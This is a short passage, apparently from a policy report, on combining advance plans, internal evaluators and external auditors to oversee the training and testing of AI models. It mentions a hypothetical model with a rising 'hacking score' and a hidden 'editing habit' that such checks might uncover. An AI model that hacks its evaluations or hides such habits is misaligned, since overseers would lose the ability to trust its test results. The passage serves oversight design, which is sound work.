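Outside auditors may be in place before either proposal takes effect. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body, told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor who reviews a company's records from time to time is less likely than an evaluator who works there to catch two weeks of late training, but could check afterwards whether the company had followed its own re-review triggers.

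The approaches work better together because each supplies something another lacks. An advance plan could set a limit on the hacking score and name the kinds of training that need new tests. Evaluators inside the company could then check the training records against the plan, and outsiders could spend a week testing the final weights. For the invented model, these checks would probably reveal the higher hacking score and give someone a fair chance of finding the editing habit. If the company then retrained the model to remove the habit, the testers would need to study the retrained version, and the limit on the hacking score would still apply.
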